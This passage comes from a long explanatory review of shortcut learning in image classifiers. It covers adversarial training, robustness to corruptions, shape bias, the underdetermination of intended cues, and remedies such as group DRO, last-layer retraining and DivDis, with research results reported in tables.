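| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Pixelation | 73.2% | 85.3% | 70.7% |
| Brightness changed | 94.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast reduced | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

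Whether adversarial training improves overall robustness to corruptions depends on how researchers combine the scores. It raised average accuracy by almost four points. Another standard score divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error, then averages the ratios. By this measure, however, the adversarially trained network was about 8% worse. For instance, its error when brightness changed was about 2.5 times the ordinary network's, although both errors were small.

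Yin and colleagues explain the pattern by frequency. Noise mostly alters high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low ones. They tested this by adding noise of a fixed size to selected frequencies. The adversarially trained network did far better than the ordinary one when the noise was in high frequencies, but made more than twice as many errors when the noise was only in the lowest frequencies.

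Frequency does not explain everything. The researchers also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, and its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network cannot easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because they carry most of the information in natural images.

The difference between fine and coarse cues probably also explains the results on both shape and backgrounds. Outlines are coarser than fur, so a network that can't use fine detail will appear to rely more on shape. Backgrounds such as meadows and beaches are coarse too, and adversarial training does not discourage a network from using them. Dunn and colleagues' finding that adversarial training protected a network against fine changes but made it more vulnerable to coarse ones fits the same account. If this is right, adversarial training reduced texture bias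 because those textures were fine, not because it makes networks avoid unintended cues in general.

### When a second shortcut takes over

Adversarial training targets invisible patterns, but a similar problem can arise when researchers suppress a cue that people can see. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made a dataset called UrbanCars to study this problem in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*. Each image has a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, to the right. The task is to say whether the car is a city type, such as a hatchback, or a country type, such as a truck. In the training data, the scene and the extra object each match the type of car 95% of the time.

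Some training methods need labels for the shortcut as well as for the car. The table gives results for one such method, which uses the labels to resample the training images, and for the researchers' own method, Last Layer Ensemble. The last three columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the scene, the object or both suggest the wrong type of car.

| Training | Accuracy with the usual correlations | Wrong scene | Wrong object | Both wrong |
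|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Resampling, scene labels only | 92.6% | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Resampling, object labels only | 93.1% | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |
| Resampling, both kinds of label | 71.1% | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Removing the object shortcut made the scene shortcut almost four times as harmful. If models choose cues by how predictive and available they are, we would expect this, because once the object no longer predicts the label, the scene still predicts it correctly 95% of the time and is easy to use.

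Methods that try to detect shortcuts automatically had a related problem. Some train a network briefly and assume that whatever it learns first is the shortcut. An ordinary network relied mostly on the scene after one pass through the data, but about equally on the scene and the object after two. When EIIL, one of these methods, used the network from the first pass, the accuracy loss from a wrong scene fell to 4.2 points, but the loss from a wrong object rose to 24.7. With the network from the second pass, the losses were 21.5 points for a wrong scene and 6.8 for a wrong object.

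The researchers found a natural example in ImageNet, where many training pictures of cartons have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to every test image cut an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. When they retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on repainted images, which make texture less useful, the watermark's effect on the carton class increased from 30 to 36 points, and the accuracy lost to misleading backgrounds increased from 5.19 to 5.66 points.

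These increases are much weaker evidence than the results on UrbanCars. ImageNet has only 50 standard test images per class, so six points is just three carton images, and the change for backgrounds is under half a point.

Larger models had some of the same trade-offs. One version of SWAG, a model trained on 3.6 billion images, handled drawings and other unusual renderings of objects much better than an ordinary network did, but misleading backgrounds reduced its accuracy by almost twice as much. CLIP showed no such trade-off in the comparison, but the watermark still affected it, possibly because one of the datasets used to train CLIP models also contains watermarked cartons. These models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may differ.

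Work on transformers suggests that shortcuts compete during ordinary training too. *MiMu* (2025) reports that transformers relied more on a background shortcut than on a watermark. When the training images contained both, performance on shifted images was between the levels seen when they contained only one, which suggests that adding the watermark made the transformers depend less on the background.

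Such trade-offs can be avoided. Last Layer Ensemble trains a separate final layer for each known type of shortcut and combines their predictions based on which kind of change an image seems to have undergone. On ImageNet, it reduced the main measures of reliance on watermarks, textures and backgrounds at the same time.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) compared several methods on UrbanCars. One of them, Sebra, roughly halved the loss from a wrong scene, while the loss from a wrong object rose from 10.1 to 14.8 points. Sebra's results varied so much between runs that this increase may be chance. The paper's own method, given a list of shortcuts written by hand, reduced the scene loss to 0.5 points and the object loss to 2.1. This method and Last Layer Ensemble both depend on people knowing which shortcuts to remove, so each combines separate remedies rather than providing one that works on every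 cue.

### Does a preference for shape make networks robust?

Training on Stylized-ImageNet makes networks rely more on shape than texture and makes them more robust to noise and blur. The dataset repaints photographs in thousands of styles, which makes texture useless for predicting the label and also makes the training images far more varied. That variety could explain the improved robustness, though many researchers attributed it to the preference for shape.

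Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these two effects in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained some networks on edge maps, line drawings that a program extracts from photographs. Edge maps keep the outlines and remove the texture without adding new styles. They then trained all the networks further on data that included ordinary photographs, from 20 ImageNet classes.

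On 400 cue-conflict images, a network trained only on ordinary photographs gave 63 shape answers. Training on stylized images raised this to 144, and training on edge maps raised it to 155. The edge-map and stylized networks were equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but only the stylized one handled corrupted images considerably better than before. If a preference for shape caused the improvement, the edge-map network should have improved at least as much.

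Networks trained on edge maps with painting styles applied had the strongest preference for shape. Blending these stylized edges with the original photographs restored the texture and greatly weakened that preference, but produced the most robust networks. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles improved robustness and that the preference for shape was "only a byproduct".

They also found that adjusting only a small set of parameters that rescale the network's internal signals could considerably increase either shape bias or robustness. Ordinary networks evidently already have some of the necessary features but give them little weight.

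Golpayegani, St-Amant and Bouguila (2024) reached a similar conclusion in a broader comparison, *Clarifying Myths About the Relationship Between Shape Bias, Accuracy, and Robustness*. They trained a ResNet-50 with each of 39 kinds of image alteration and tested each network on 17 sets of changed images. Networks with a higher shape bias usually did better on changes of style, such as sketches and silhouettes, but worse on noise and blur. The link with style is partly automatic, because the cue-conflict images used to measure shape bias were also one of the five style tests.

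Darkening the images, which has no obvious connection with shape, helped most overall, followed by distorting them on a grid and shifting them sideways. Golpayegani and colleagues suggest that ImageNet photographs have similar lighting, show objects from few angles and usually place them in the centre. On this explanation, each alteration helped by adding variety that the training data lacked.

*Robustifying Deep Vision Models Through Shape Sensitization* (2022), by contrast, reports that measures of shape use correlate with robustness and accuracy across models, and that its shape-based training raised the ImageNet accuracy of vision transformers by more than five points. But this method also alters the training images, so the correlation does not establish whether the gains came from shape use or from more varied training images. AutoAugment's strong results on fog and contrast suggest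 that variety was responsible, since its designers tuned it for accuracy on ordinary images.

There is less evidence on whether training for shape makes a network harder to attack. Shi and colleagues reported that suppressing repetitive texture gave some protection. However, Yin and colleagues found that ordinary networks are vulnerable to changes at nearly every frequency, so an attacker who cannot use fine detail can use coarser patterns instead. They therefore do not expect image compression, which removes fine detail, to stop a determined attacker.

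In the two-cue calculation, discarding a cue that a small change can reverse makes a model harder to attack, but discarding a strong cue makes it easier to attack, because the attacker has fewer cues to change. So whether giving up texture helps depends on how strong the texture is in the images and whether the network has learned to use shape.

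## Who decides which cue is the intended one?

The training data don't determine which cue is the intended one, so every remedy for a shortcut begins with a human decision. Engineers who use adversarial training choose which changes to an image should not change its label, and those who use Last Layer Ensemble list the shortcuts they want to suppress.

### Rules that fit the same data

Suppose that every cow in a training set stands on grass and that no other picture contains any. The rule f, "say cow if there is a cow", and the rule g, "say cow if there is grass", then give the same label to every image. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the designers meant f and not g:

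P(f | data) / P(g | data) = [P(f) / P(g)] × [P(data | f) / P(data | g)].

Both rules predict every label in the training set, so the last fraction is 1. Seeing the data therefore doesn't change the odds, however many images the set contains. Any reason to prefer f has to come from outside the data, for example from knowledge of the task. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

Adding images helps distinguish between rules only if the rules label some of those images differently, and ruling out the rule g still leaves many rivals. With two classes, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to label ten new images, and for each one, some rule produces those labels and also fits the training set.

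The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". Something is grue if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect emeralds to be green after t, not blue. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this puzzle to neural networks.

Goodman pointed out that "grue" seems contrived only because we define it in terms of "green" and "blue", which requires mentioning a date. Let "bleen" mean blue before t or green after it. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", so green would seem contrived to them. Goodman concluded that people favour "green" only because they have always used it. W. V. Quine replied that the habit has its roots in evolution, which shaped human perception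 to notice properties that helped our ancestors survive.

A neural network does not share that ancestry, and what is simple for it depends on its design. In the stars-and-moons experiment, the fully connected network learned the location rule, but the convolutional network trained on the same images did not. Simplicity therefore doesn't identify the intended rule unless what is simple for the network is also simple for its designers.

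Even networks with the same design can learn different rules. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. Accuracy on the ordinary test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. They found a similar pattern in networks that grade retinal photographs for eye disease. These networks performed about equally well on the usual test but diverged on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

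An engineer who chose among the 50 networks by their ordinary test scores would in effect be choosing at random how well the system handles pixelated images. The experiment shows that the training data and the network's design together can fail to determine which rule a network learns, though it doesn't identify the cues behind the differences.

### Small by whose measure?

Ilyas and colleagues use the same reasoning to argue that adversarial vulnerability is human-centric. A network that relies on a predictive pattern people can't see has done what it was trained to do, so the mismatch is between the patterns it uses and the ones people use.

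An artificial task with two overlapping clouds of points makes the mismatch precise. Vulnerability in this task depends on the difference between the distance measure that follows from how the data vary and the one people choose when they limit an attacker. In the earlier example of cues A and B, the attacker's change is small in pixels, the measure people use, but enormous relative to how much cue B normally varies.

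Some methods for explaining a network's decisions favour explanations that look sensible to people. If the network relies on patterns people cannot see, such an explanation hides part of what it uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations that are both faithful to the network and meaningful to people require a change in how it is trained.

People also decide what counts as an adversarial example. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) points out that a program can search for a change that raises the loss, but only a person can judge whether the picture still shows the same thing. When Mądry and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained network that reads handwritten digits, the search sometimes deleted part of the loop of a 9 and left a 7 or a 4. The network's answer changed, but a person's would have changed too, so nobody would call this a failure of the network.

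### Neither signal nor noise

Ilyas and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that some invisible patterns are not noise, because the patterns help to classify new photographs. Buckner warns against concluding that they must therefore be features of the objects. He proposes that they could instead be artefacts, produced by an interaction between the object and the method of observing or processing it.

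His simplest example is lens flare, the streaks and discs that appear when a camera points towards a bright light. Flare reliably indicates where the light is, but its appearance depends on the lens, and the scene contains no glowing discs. The Gibbs phenomenon is a mathematical example. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden jump, the curve overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height.

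Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where he used to cycle. Sunlight flickering through the trees gave him migraine auras, visual disturbances that he had nowhere else during his stay. The aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a property of the forest.

An artefact can thus pass a same-distribution test. Some properties that people can't see are real, so invisibility doesn't identify an artefact either. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour-detecting cell and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain to people. Whether something is an artefact can even depend on the purpose. Lens flare spoils a survey photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams deliberately added it to his first *Star Trek* film.

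Buckner therefore calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning and suggests three ways to build one. Researchers could classify the useful but fragile features and work out which design choices produce each type. They could also use triangulation, as sociologists do when no single method is trustworthy. If very different methods find the same feature, it is less likely to be a product of any one of them. Finally, they could intervene on a feature and see what else changes. Treating the migraine changes nothing in the forest, but if altering a pattern in a protein changes how the protein folds, the pattern is probably real.

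The experiments described earlier are a partial triangulation, and their results are mixed. The invisible patterns are useful to networks with different architectures, but Li and colleagues found that they are much less useful to networks trained without labels. The patterns could therefore still be artefacts of learning from labels. Superposition is another possible source of artefacts.

Intervention is harder to apply to photographs than Buckner's examples suggest. Editing a picture of a cat doesn't change the cat, whether the edit erases an invisible pattern or the ears, so it can't distinguish between the two cues. The informative test is to change the animal and see whether the pattern changes, which nobody can do for a picture collected from the internet.

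### Do people respond to these patterns?

One could try to avoid these difficulties by defining an unintended cue as one that people do not use. This definition assumes that people are insensitive to the patterns that attackers alter, which several experiments have tested.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, made two altered versions of the same photograph. For example, they changed one copy of an omelette photograph so that networks would answer "cat" and the other so that they would answer "truck". Participants saw the two side by side for as long as they liked and had to choose the more cat-like one or, in other rounds, the more truck-like one.

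In *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), people chose the version that the alteration favoured 52% of the time when no pixel value had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. Guessing would give 50%. The effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with larger changes. People's choices between the same two pictures changed with the question, so they were not just picking the more distorted one. Participants typically felt that their choices were arbitrary.

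A neural network not used to make the alterations chose the favoured version 85.3% of the time. When people only had to name what was in a picture, they made few mistakes, even with changes of 16 levels. People therefore seem to register some of the information in these patterns but give it almost no weight.

People may also be responding to only part of the alteration. When participants compared the two directly, they preferred alterations designed with an attention-based network to ones designed with a convolutional network. The attention-based alterations contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated with the difference in edge strength, so some of the effect may come from faint traces of shape. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) also reports that ordinary attacks naturally produce alterations with features people can identify.

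Attacks designed differently can have much larger effects. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023), people saw altered photographs for a fifth of a second and chose among nine categories, such as "dog", "crab" and "insect". Alterations designed to fool an ordinary network had little effect on people, but alterations of the same size designed to fool an adversarially trained network moved about 90% of answers away from the original category. When the alterations targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

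The limit on the total change to each image was 30, which is about 20 brightness levels per number if spread evenly over the image's 150,528 numbers. That is ten times the smallest change in Veerabadran and colleagues' study. But random changes of the same size do not affect people's answers, and neither did blending in a picture from the target category, so the adversarially trained network had evidently found features that influence people's answers.

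*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) sets a strict standard for an adversarial example that works on people: a small change to any picture, such as one of bananas, should make them see any class chosen in advance, such as a crocodile. Neither experiment fully meets this standard, because the changes in one were small but hardly affected people's choices, while those in the other had a strong effect but were much larger.

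*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) presents evidence that adversarial training does not make networks use the cues that people use, although Gaziv and colleagues' results might suggest that it does. The study used four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, to generate images on which pairs of them sharply disagreed. When people classified these images, their answers showed that the classifiers' category boundaries were still "markedly misaligned" with their own. Some misalignment follows from the method, since at most one of two classifiers that disagree can match a person's answer. But the disagreements show that these networks did not converge on one human-like rule, even though they all resist small attacks.

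### When people overlook the better cue

Even a perfect description of human vision would not always be the right target. Bell and Wang observe that developers often want a system to outperform people, and they cite claims of superhuman performance in medical diagnosis. A system could outperform doctors by weighing familiar signs more consistently, but it might also use a sign that doctors have never noticed. Buckner speculates that networks predict protein folding so well because they detect patterns that are spread across the whole molecule and that people cannot grasp.

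In relabelling experiments, Mouton and colleagues found patterns in tissue images and chest X-rays that predict the label but that people overlook. Some might be traces of disease, which a hospital would want a network to use. Others might come from the scanner or the way a laboratory prepared the sample. A rule against cues that people do not use would exclude both kinds.

Designers may also want a network to use fine texture, even though networks, like people, can find a coarser cue easier to use. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* examined tasks that depend on fine, repetitive detail, such as identifying types of bowel tissue, fabric or ground. The researchers split each image into components, from gradual changes in brightness to the finest detail. They removed some components from both the training and the test images, trained new networks and compared their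 accuracy.

Removing a few of the lowest-frequency components improved accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10%. A ResNet-50's accuracy on bowel tissue rose from 84% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, where shape matters more, the gain was only 0.6%. The researchers attribute the low-frequency components to background effects such as shading and the camera. These components are few and simple, so a network learns them quickly, whereas the fine detail that identifies a tissue is spread over many components.

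The easy cue did harm in these tasks even when the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, as it did in Shah and colleagues' artificial data but not in most of the earlier examples.

Removing the low frequencies also improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40%. This figure is less informative than it looks because the researchers added the fog first, so removing the low frequencies also removed some of the fog. Accuracy rose by up to 8% in a test that avoids this problem, which used photographs of everyday objects and animals in unfamiliar surroundings, such as water or autumn leaves.

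Not all large pretrained models avoided the problem. Hibou-L, a 300-million-parameter model pretrained on tissue images, scored 90% on bowel tissue and did about as well without the lowest frequencies. CONCH, a model of similar size trained on tissue images and text, scored 82%, lower than the small ResNet-50.

These results support the opposite of the usual advice about texture. For a task like this, adversarial training would probably make a model stop using the intended cue and keep using the shortcut.

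With pictures of galaxies and satellite images of land, by contrast, removing the lowest frequencies lowered accuracy by about 1% on ordinary test images but raised it by 3% to 7% on corrupted ones. The researchers do not call the coarse cue a shortcut here, because their definition requires that removing a shortcut improve accuracy on ordinary images. Relying on the cue would count as a shortcut under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues.

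### Three standards that can disagree

Researchers who call a cue wrong may mean that people would not use it, that it stops working when the data change, or that it has no causal link to the label. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the second meaning. It calls features such as backgrounds and textures "spurious" because their connection with the label tends to change when real-world data shift. Statisticians use the causal meaning and call a correlation spurious if it arises by chance or because some other factor affects both variables.

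The standards mostly agree about grass as a cue for cows, but each cue in the table fails a different standard. The first two come from the literature, and the third is hypothetical.

| Cue and what it predicts | Would people use it? | Does it work in the intended use? | Is there a causal link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ink marks around a mole, as a sign of cancer | Yes | No | Yes |
| Moonlight, as a sign of how far the tide will rise and fall | Yes | Yes | No |
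| A faint pattern that a disease leaves in tissue | No | Yes | Yes |

D'Amour and colleagues describe a network trained on photographs of moles that came to rely on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around the moles they suspected were cancerous. Another doctor would also take the ink as a warning. The disease is an indirect cause of the ink, because it changes how the mole looks, which affects whether the first doctor marks it. The marks may even reflect something that doctor learned that the photograph does not show, in which case the most accurate rule for these photographs has to use them. But a hospital would use the network to help doctors judge a mole before anyone has drawn any marks.

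Bell and Wang give the example of moonlight and tides. The phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, but neither causes the other, so lighting up a beach would not change the tide. The correlation is spurious by the statistical definition, but it is stable enough that a model could use it to predict tides fairly well.

The hypothetical tissue pattern fails only because people cannot see it. A pattern caused by the laboratory's equipment would fail the other two standards as well, and a person looking at the image could not tell which pattern it contained.

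Each standard also leaves further choices open. Anyone who defines the intended cue by what people do, for example, has to specify which people and in what circumstances. Bell and Wang note that most psychological research uses participants from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, and that some findings about visual perception differ substantially elsewhere. Instructions also affect what people do, as Geirhos and Michaelis found when they asked participants to go by texture.

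Testing a cue on changed data requires choosing how to change the data. A cue might still work in another city but not on another continent. The ink marks would be useful to a hospital that wanted a second opinion only on moles that doctors had already marked. Applying the causal standard requires knowing what causes what, which is rarely possible from a fixed collection of images.

The list of permitted labels also affects which cues count as intended. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph of a person holding up a fish. Its label is "tench", the species of fish, and ImageNet has no class for "angler" or "person", so the person counts as an irrelevant cue for this task. If the list had included "angler", the person would have been part of the intended concept.

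Some cues are objectionable even though they are predictive and stable. Online abuse often targets minority groups, so a mention of such a group helps predict that a comment is abusive. But a filter that relies on this cue will also remove harmless comments by and about the people it is meant to protect. Accuracy figures can measure how often that happens, but someone still has to decide how much is acceptable. Bell and Wang cite a proposal that the intended users and others with different interests should help developers define the tests for such systems.

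## How can the intended concept be conveyed to a model?

Labels cannot distinguish between two rules that agree on every training example, so designers need another way to get their choice of cue into the training procedure. They can state which changes to an input should not matter, mark the examples on which a shortcut fails, choose among candidate rules, or build in an assumption about what intended cues are like.

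### Stating which changes should not matter

Adversarial training conveys to a model that small changes to the pixels should not alter its answer. Ilyas and colleagues worked out the effect of this training on a classifier in the task with two overlapping clouds of points, which is simple enough to solve exactly.

Each input x is a list of measurements. It comes from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud centred on μ if its label is +1 and on −μ if its label is −1. A matrix Σ records how much the measurements vary within a class. Ordinary training estimates μ and Σ, and the classifier then answers with the sign of

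xᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ.

If the measurements vary independently, each one's weight is its average for the +1 class divided by its variance. A measurement that hardly varies within a class gets a large weight, even if its averages for the two classes are close together.

The classifier is therefore sensitive to the size of a change relative to the usual variation in the data, whereas the attacker's limit applies to ordinary distance in pixels. Ilyas and colleagues calculated how much damage this mismatch allows. For an attacker who pays a penalty for larger changes, the extra loss is

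Σᵢ [(C sᵢ / (C sᵢ − 1))² − 1],

where the sum runs over the independent directions in the data, sᵢ is the variance in direction i, and C sets the size of the penalty. With C = 4 and two directions that both have a variance of 1, the extra loss is about 1.6. If the variances are 1.7 and 0.3, which have the same total, it is about 35.4, and nearly all of it comes from the direction with little variation. The extra loss is smallest when the variances are equal, because the two distances then agree.

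Adversarial training leaves the estimate of μ unchanged but replaces Σ with

½Σ + (1/λ) I + √((1/λ) Σ + ¼Σ²).

Here I is the matrix for a cloud that varies equally in every direction, which corresponds to the attacker's distance. The number 1/λ is zero when there is no attacker and grows with the attacker's limit, so training blends the distance in the data with the distance that people chose. (The formula holds for limits below a certain size.)

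Suppose a coarse measurement averages ±1 with a variance of 1, and a fine one averages ±0.1 with a variance of 0.0025.

| 1/λ | Weight on the coarse measurement | Weight on the fine measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 1 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

Adversarial training in effect treats the fine measurement as noisier than it is. This lowers accuracy, because the fine measurement alone would classify about 98% of examples correctly, compared with about 84% for the coarse one.

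Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial training imposes a prior, meaning an expectation about features that does not come from the data. This prior need not reduce accuracy. They describe a dataset on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, but training with standard loss functions produces one that is accurate and fragile. Adversarial training finds the robust one, so in this case the prior only selects among classifiers that fit the data equally well.

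Engineers can use this method without a list of shortcuts, but they need a mathematical description of the harmless changes. A limit on pixel changes does not cover replacing a meadow with another background, and networks trained with such a limit can even rely more on backgrounds.

Some methods specify larger changes, such as changes of style. *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (Fu, Dong and Meng, 2025) studied networks that learn without labels by filling in hidden parts of pictures. As training continued, one network kept improving on ordinary photographs, but its performance on photographs repainted in another style peaked midway, then declined. Repainting the training pictures did not solve the problem when the network had to reproduce the repainted version, because it could learn to copy the style.

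Fu and colleagues therefore propose varying the unwanted property in the input while keeping the training signal the same. Their method trains a network to represent a photograph and its repainted copy alike, and assigns any remaining differences to a separate "style" component. They report better results on tests of shortcut learning, but the method takes 40% more computing time. Someone also still has to decide that style is irrelevant. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that texture can be highly informative when the classes are very similar. In a task such as identifying tissue, their method could remove the intended cue.

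### Labelling the cases where the shortcut fails

A designer who suspects a particular shortcut can mark the examples on which it fails. For the Waterbirds dataset, this means recording the background as well as the bird, which sorts the images into four groups. Sagawa and colleagues used such labels in a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, but group DRO minimises

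max E[ℓ(f(x), y)],

where the average runs over the images in one group and the maximum runs over the groups. The procedure keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. It then scales each update to the network by the weight of the example's group. The network never receives the group label as an input, so nobody has to supply one for new images.

With standard settings, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group from 60.0% to 76.9%. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in celebrity photographs and gender is the shortcut, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without group DRO. Memorisation was the obstacle, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, which makes minimising the worst group's loss equivalent to minimising the average loss.

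Sagawa and colleagues then prevented memorisation with a strong penalty on large weights. With this penalty, group DRO reached 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while ordinary training fell to 21.3% and 37.8%. A network that cannot fit every training example has to make some errors, and under ordinary training it makes them in the rare group.

Adding C/√n to each group's loss raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds a little further, to 90.5%. Here n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. The smallest group has 56 images and the largest has 3,498, so the added term is about eight times as large for the smallest.

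The table compares three methods after a wider search for good settings. "Equal sampling" shows the network each group equally often. In MultiNLI, a task about pairs of sentences, the shortcut is to treat words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.7% (97.0%) | 47.8% (94.9%) | 66.4% (82.8%) |
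| Equal sampling | 88.0% (95.1%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 64.8% (81.2%) |
| Group DRO | 91.4% (93.5%) | 88.9% (92.9%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Equal sampling, a simpler way to use the same labels, produced most of the gain on the two image tasks. On MultiNLI, it overemphasised a rare group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO requires someone to know the shortcut and label it in every training example, although Sagawa and colleagues found signs that imperfect groups can still work. The training data must also contain enough examples where the shortcut fails. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) examines group DRO and other corrections when data is very limited and the spurious correlation is extremely strong. It warns that a network can easily overfit the few examples where the shortcut fails and keep using the shortcut.

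### Features learned but not used

Labelling every training image may be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, train a network in the ordinary way, then replace its final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features. They fit the new layer on a small set of images in which all the groups are equally common. The background does not predict the label in this set, so giving it weight does not improve the new layer's predictions.

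On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. The result is about as good as group DRO's, and the method needs far fewer group labels. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA and from 65.9% to 74.7% on MultiNLI, where it was a little below group DRO's.

The method can work only if the rest of the network already computes useful features of the birds. To check whether it does, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different levels of correlation between bird type and background. They then tested the networks on images of birds with scenery and on the same birds against plain grey.

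| Training images in which the background matched the bird | Worst-group accuracy with scenery | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any pictures of birds against the wrong background. It did badly on such pictures, but with the background removed it recognised birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. In the failures, the background evidence outweighed the bird evidence, and changing the weights can correct this.

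These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird, so they may have learned the bird features there. Another test used the stacked images without such pretraining. In these images, a digit is the shortcut and the picture below it is the intended cue. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a simple classifier could recover the intended cue from the network's last convolutional layer almost as well as a network trained on that cue alone.

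When the digit always matched the label, recovery still worked well if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore the photographs therefore tells us which cue determines a network's answer. The network may still represent the cue it ignores, unless the shortcut is both perfect and much simpler than that cue.

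Texture bias seems to lie in the layers before the last one. Retraining only the last layer of an ImageNet network on repainted images raised its shape bias from 21.4% to 34.0%, whereas training a whole network on those images produced a shape bias of 81.4%.

Retraining the last layer may also leave a network partly reliant on shortcuts. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but that the network remains susceptible to spurious correlations. Good worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a network has stopped using a shortcut.

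### Choosing among rules that disagree

Group labels do not help a designer who does not know the shortcut, and group DRO needs training examples on which the shortcut fails. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, propose learning several rules and choosing between them afterwards. In their example, every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. One rule classifies by the animal and another by the ground, and both classify every training image correctly.

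DivDis trains one network with several final layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the labelled images. The heads also make predictions for a second, unlabelled set of images from the setting where people will use the model. On this second set, training minimises the mutual information between the heads' predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's.

Suppose the unlabelled set contains equal numbers of cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. If both heads classify by the ground and always agree, the mutual information between their predictions is 1 bit. If they always disagree, it is still 1 bit, because each answer determines the other. If one head classifies by the animal and the other by the ground, it is 0. Minimising mutual information therefore favours heads that use different cues, while rewarding disagreement could produce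 two heads that use the same cue in opposite ways.

Someone then labels a few of the images on which the heads disagree most, and the most accurate head becomes the classifier. In this example, one labelled photograph of a cow on sand is enough. A person can also choose a head by looking at heat maps. On the stacked images of digits and vehicles, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's the photograph.

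Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matched the bird in training. With two heads and 16 labels, it was 82.4% accurate on the worst group. Averaging two separately trained networks gave 34.8%, and choosing the better of the two gave 36.0%, so most of the gain came from making the heads differ. With only 4 labels, DivDis did better than two other methods that used 128 labels to correct an ordinary network. On images of tumour tissue from a new hospital, it was 90.4% accurate, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative that also used unlabelled images.

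DivDis doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance, but the unlabelled images must include cases where the shortcut and the intended cue predict different labels. If a model can detect a collapsed lung from the chest tube used to treat it, an example that Lee and colleagues also use, the set would need X-rays of collapsed lungs that have not been treated. One of the heads must also learn the intended rule. On CelebA, DivDis scored only 55.0% on the worst group, well below several other methods.

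### Modelling the whole image

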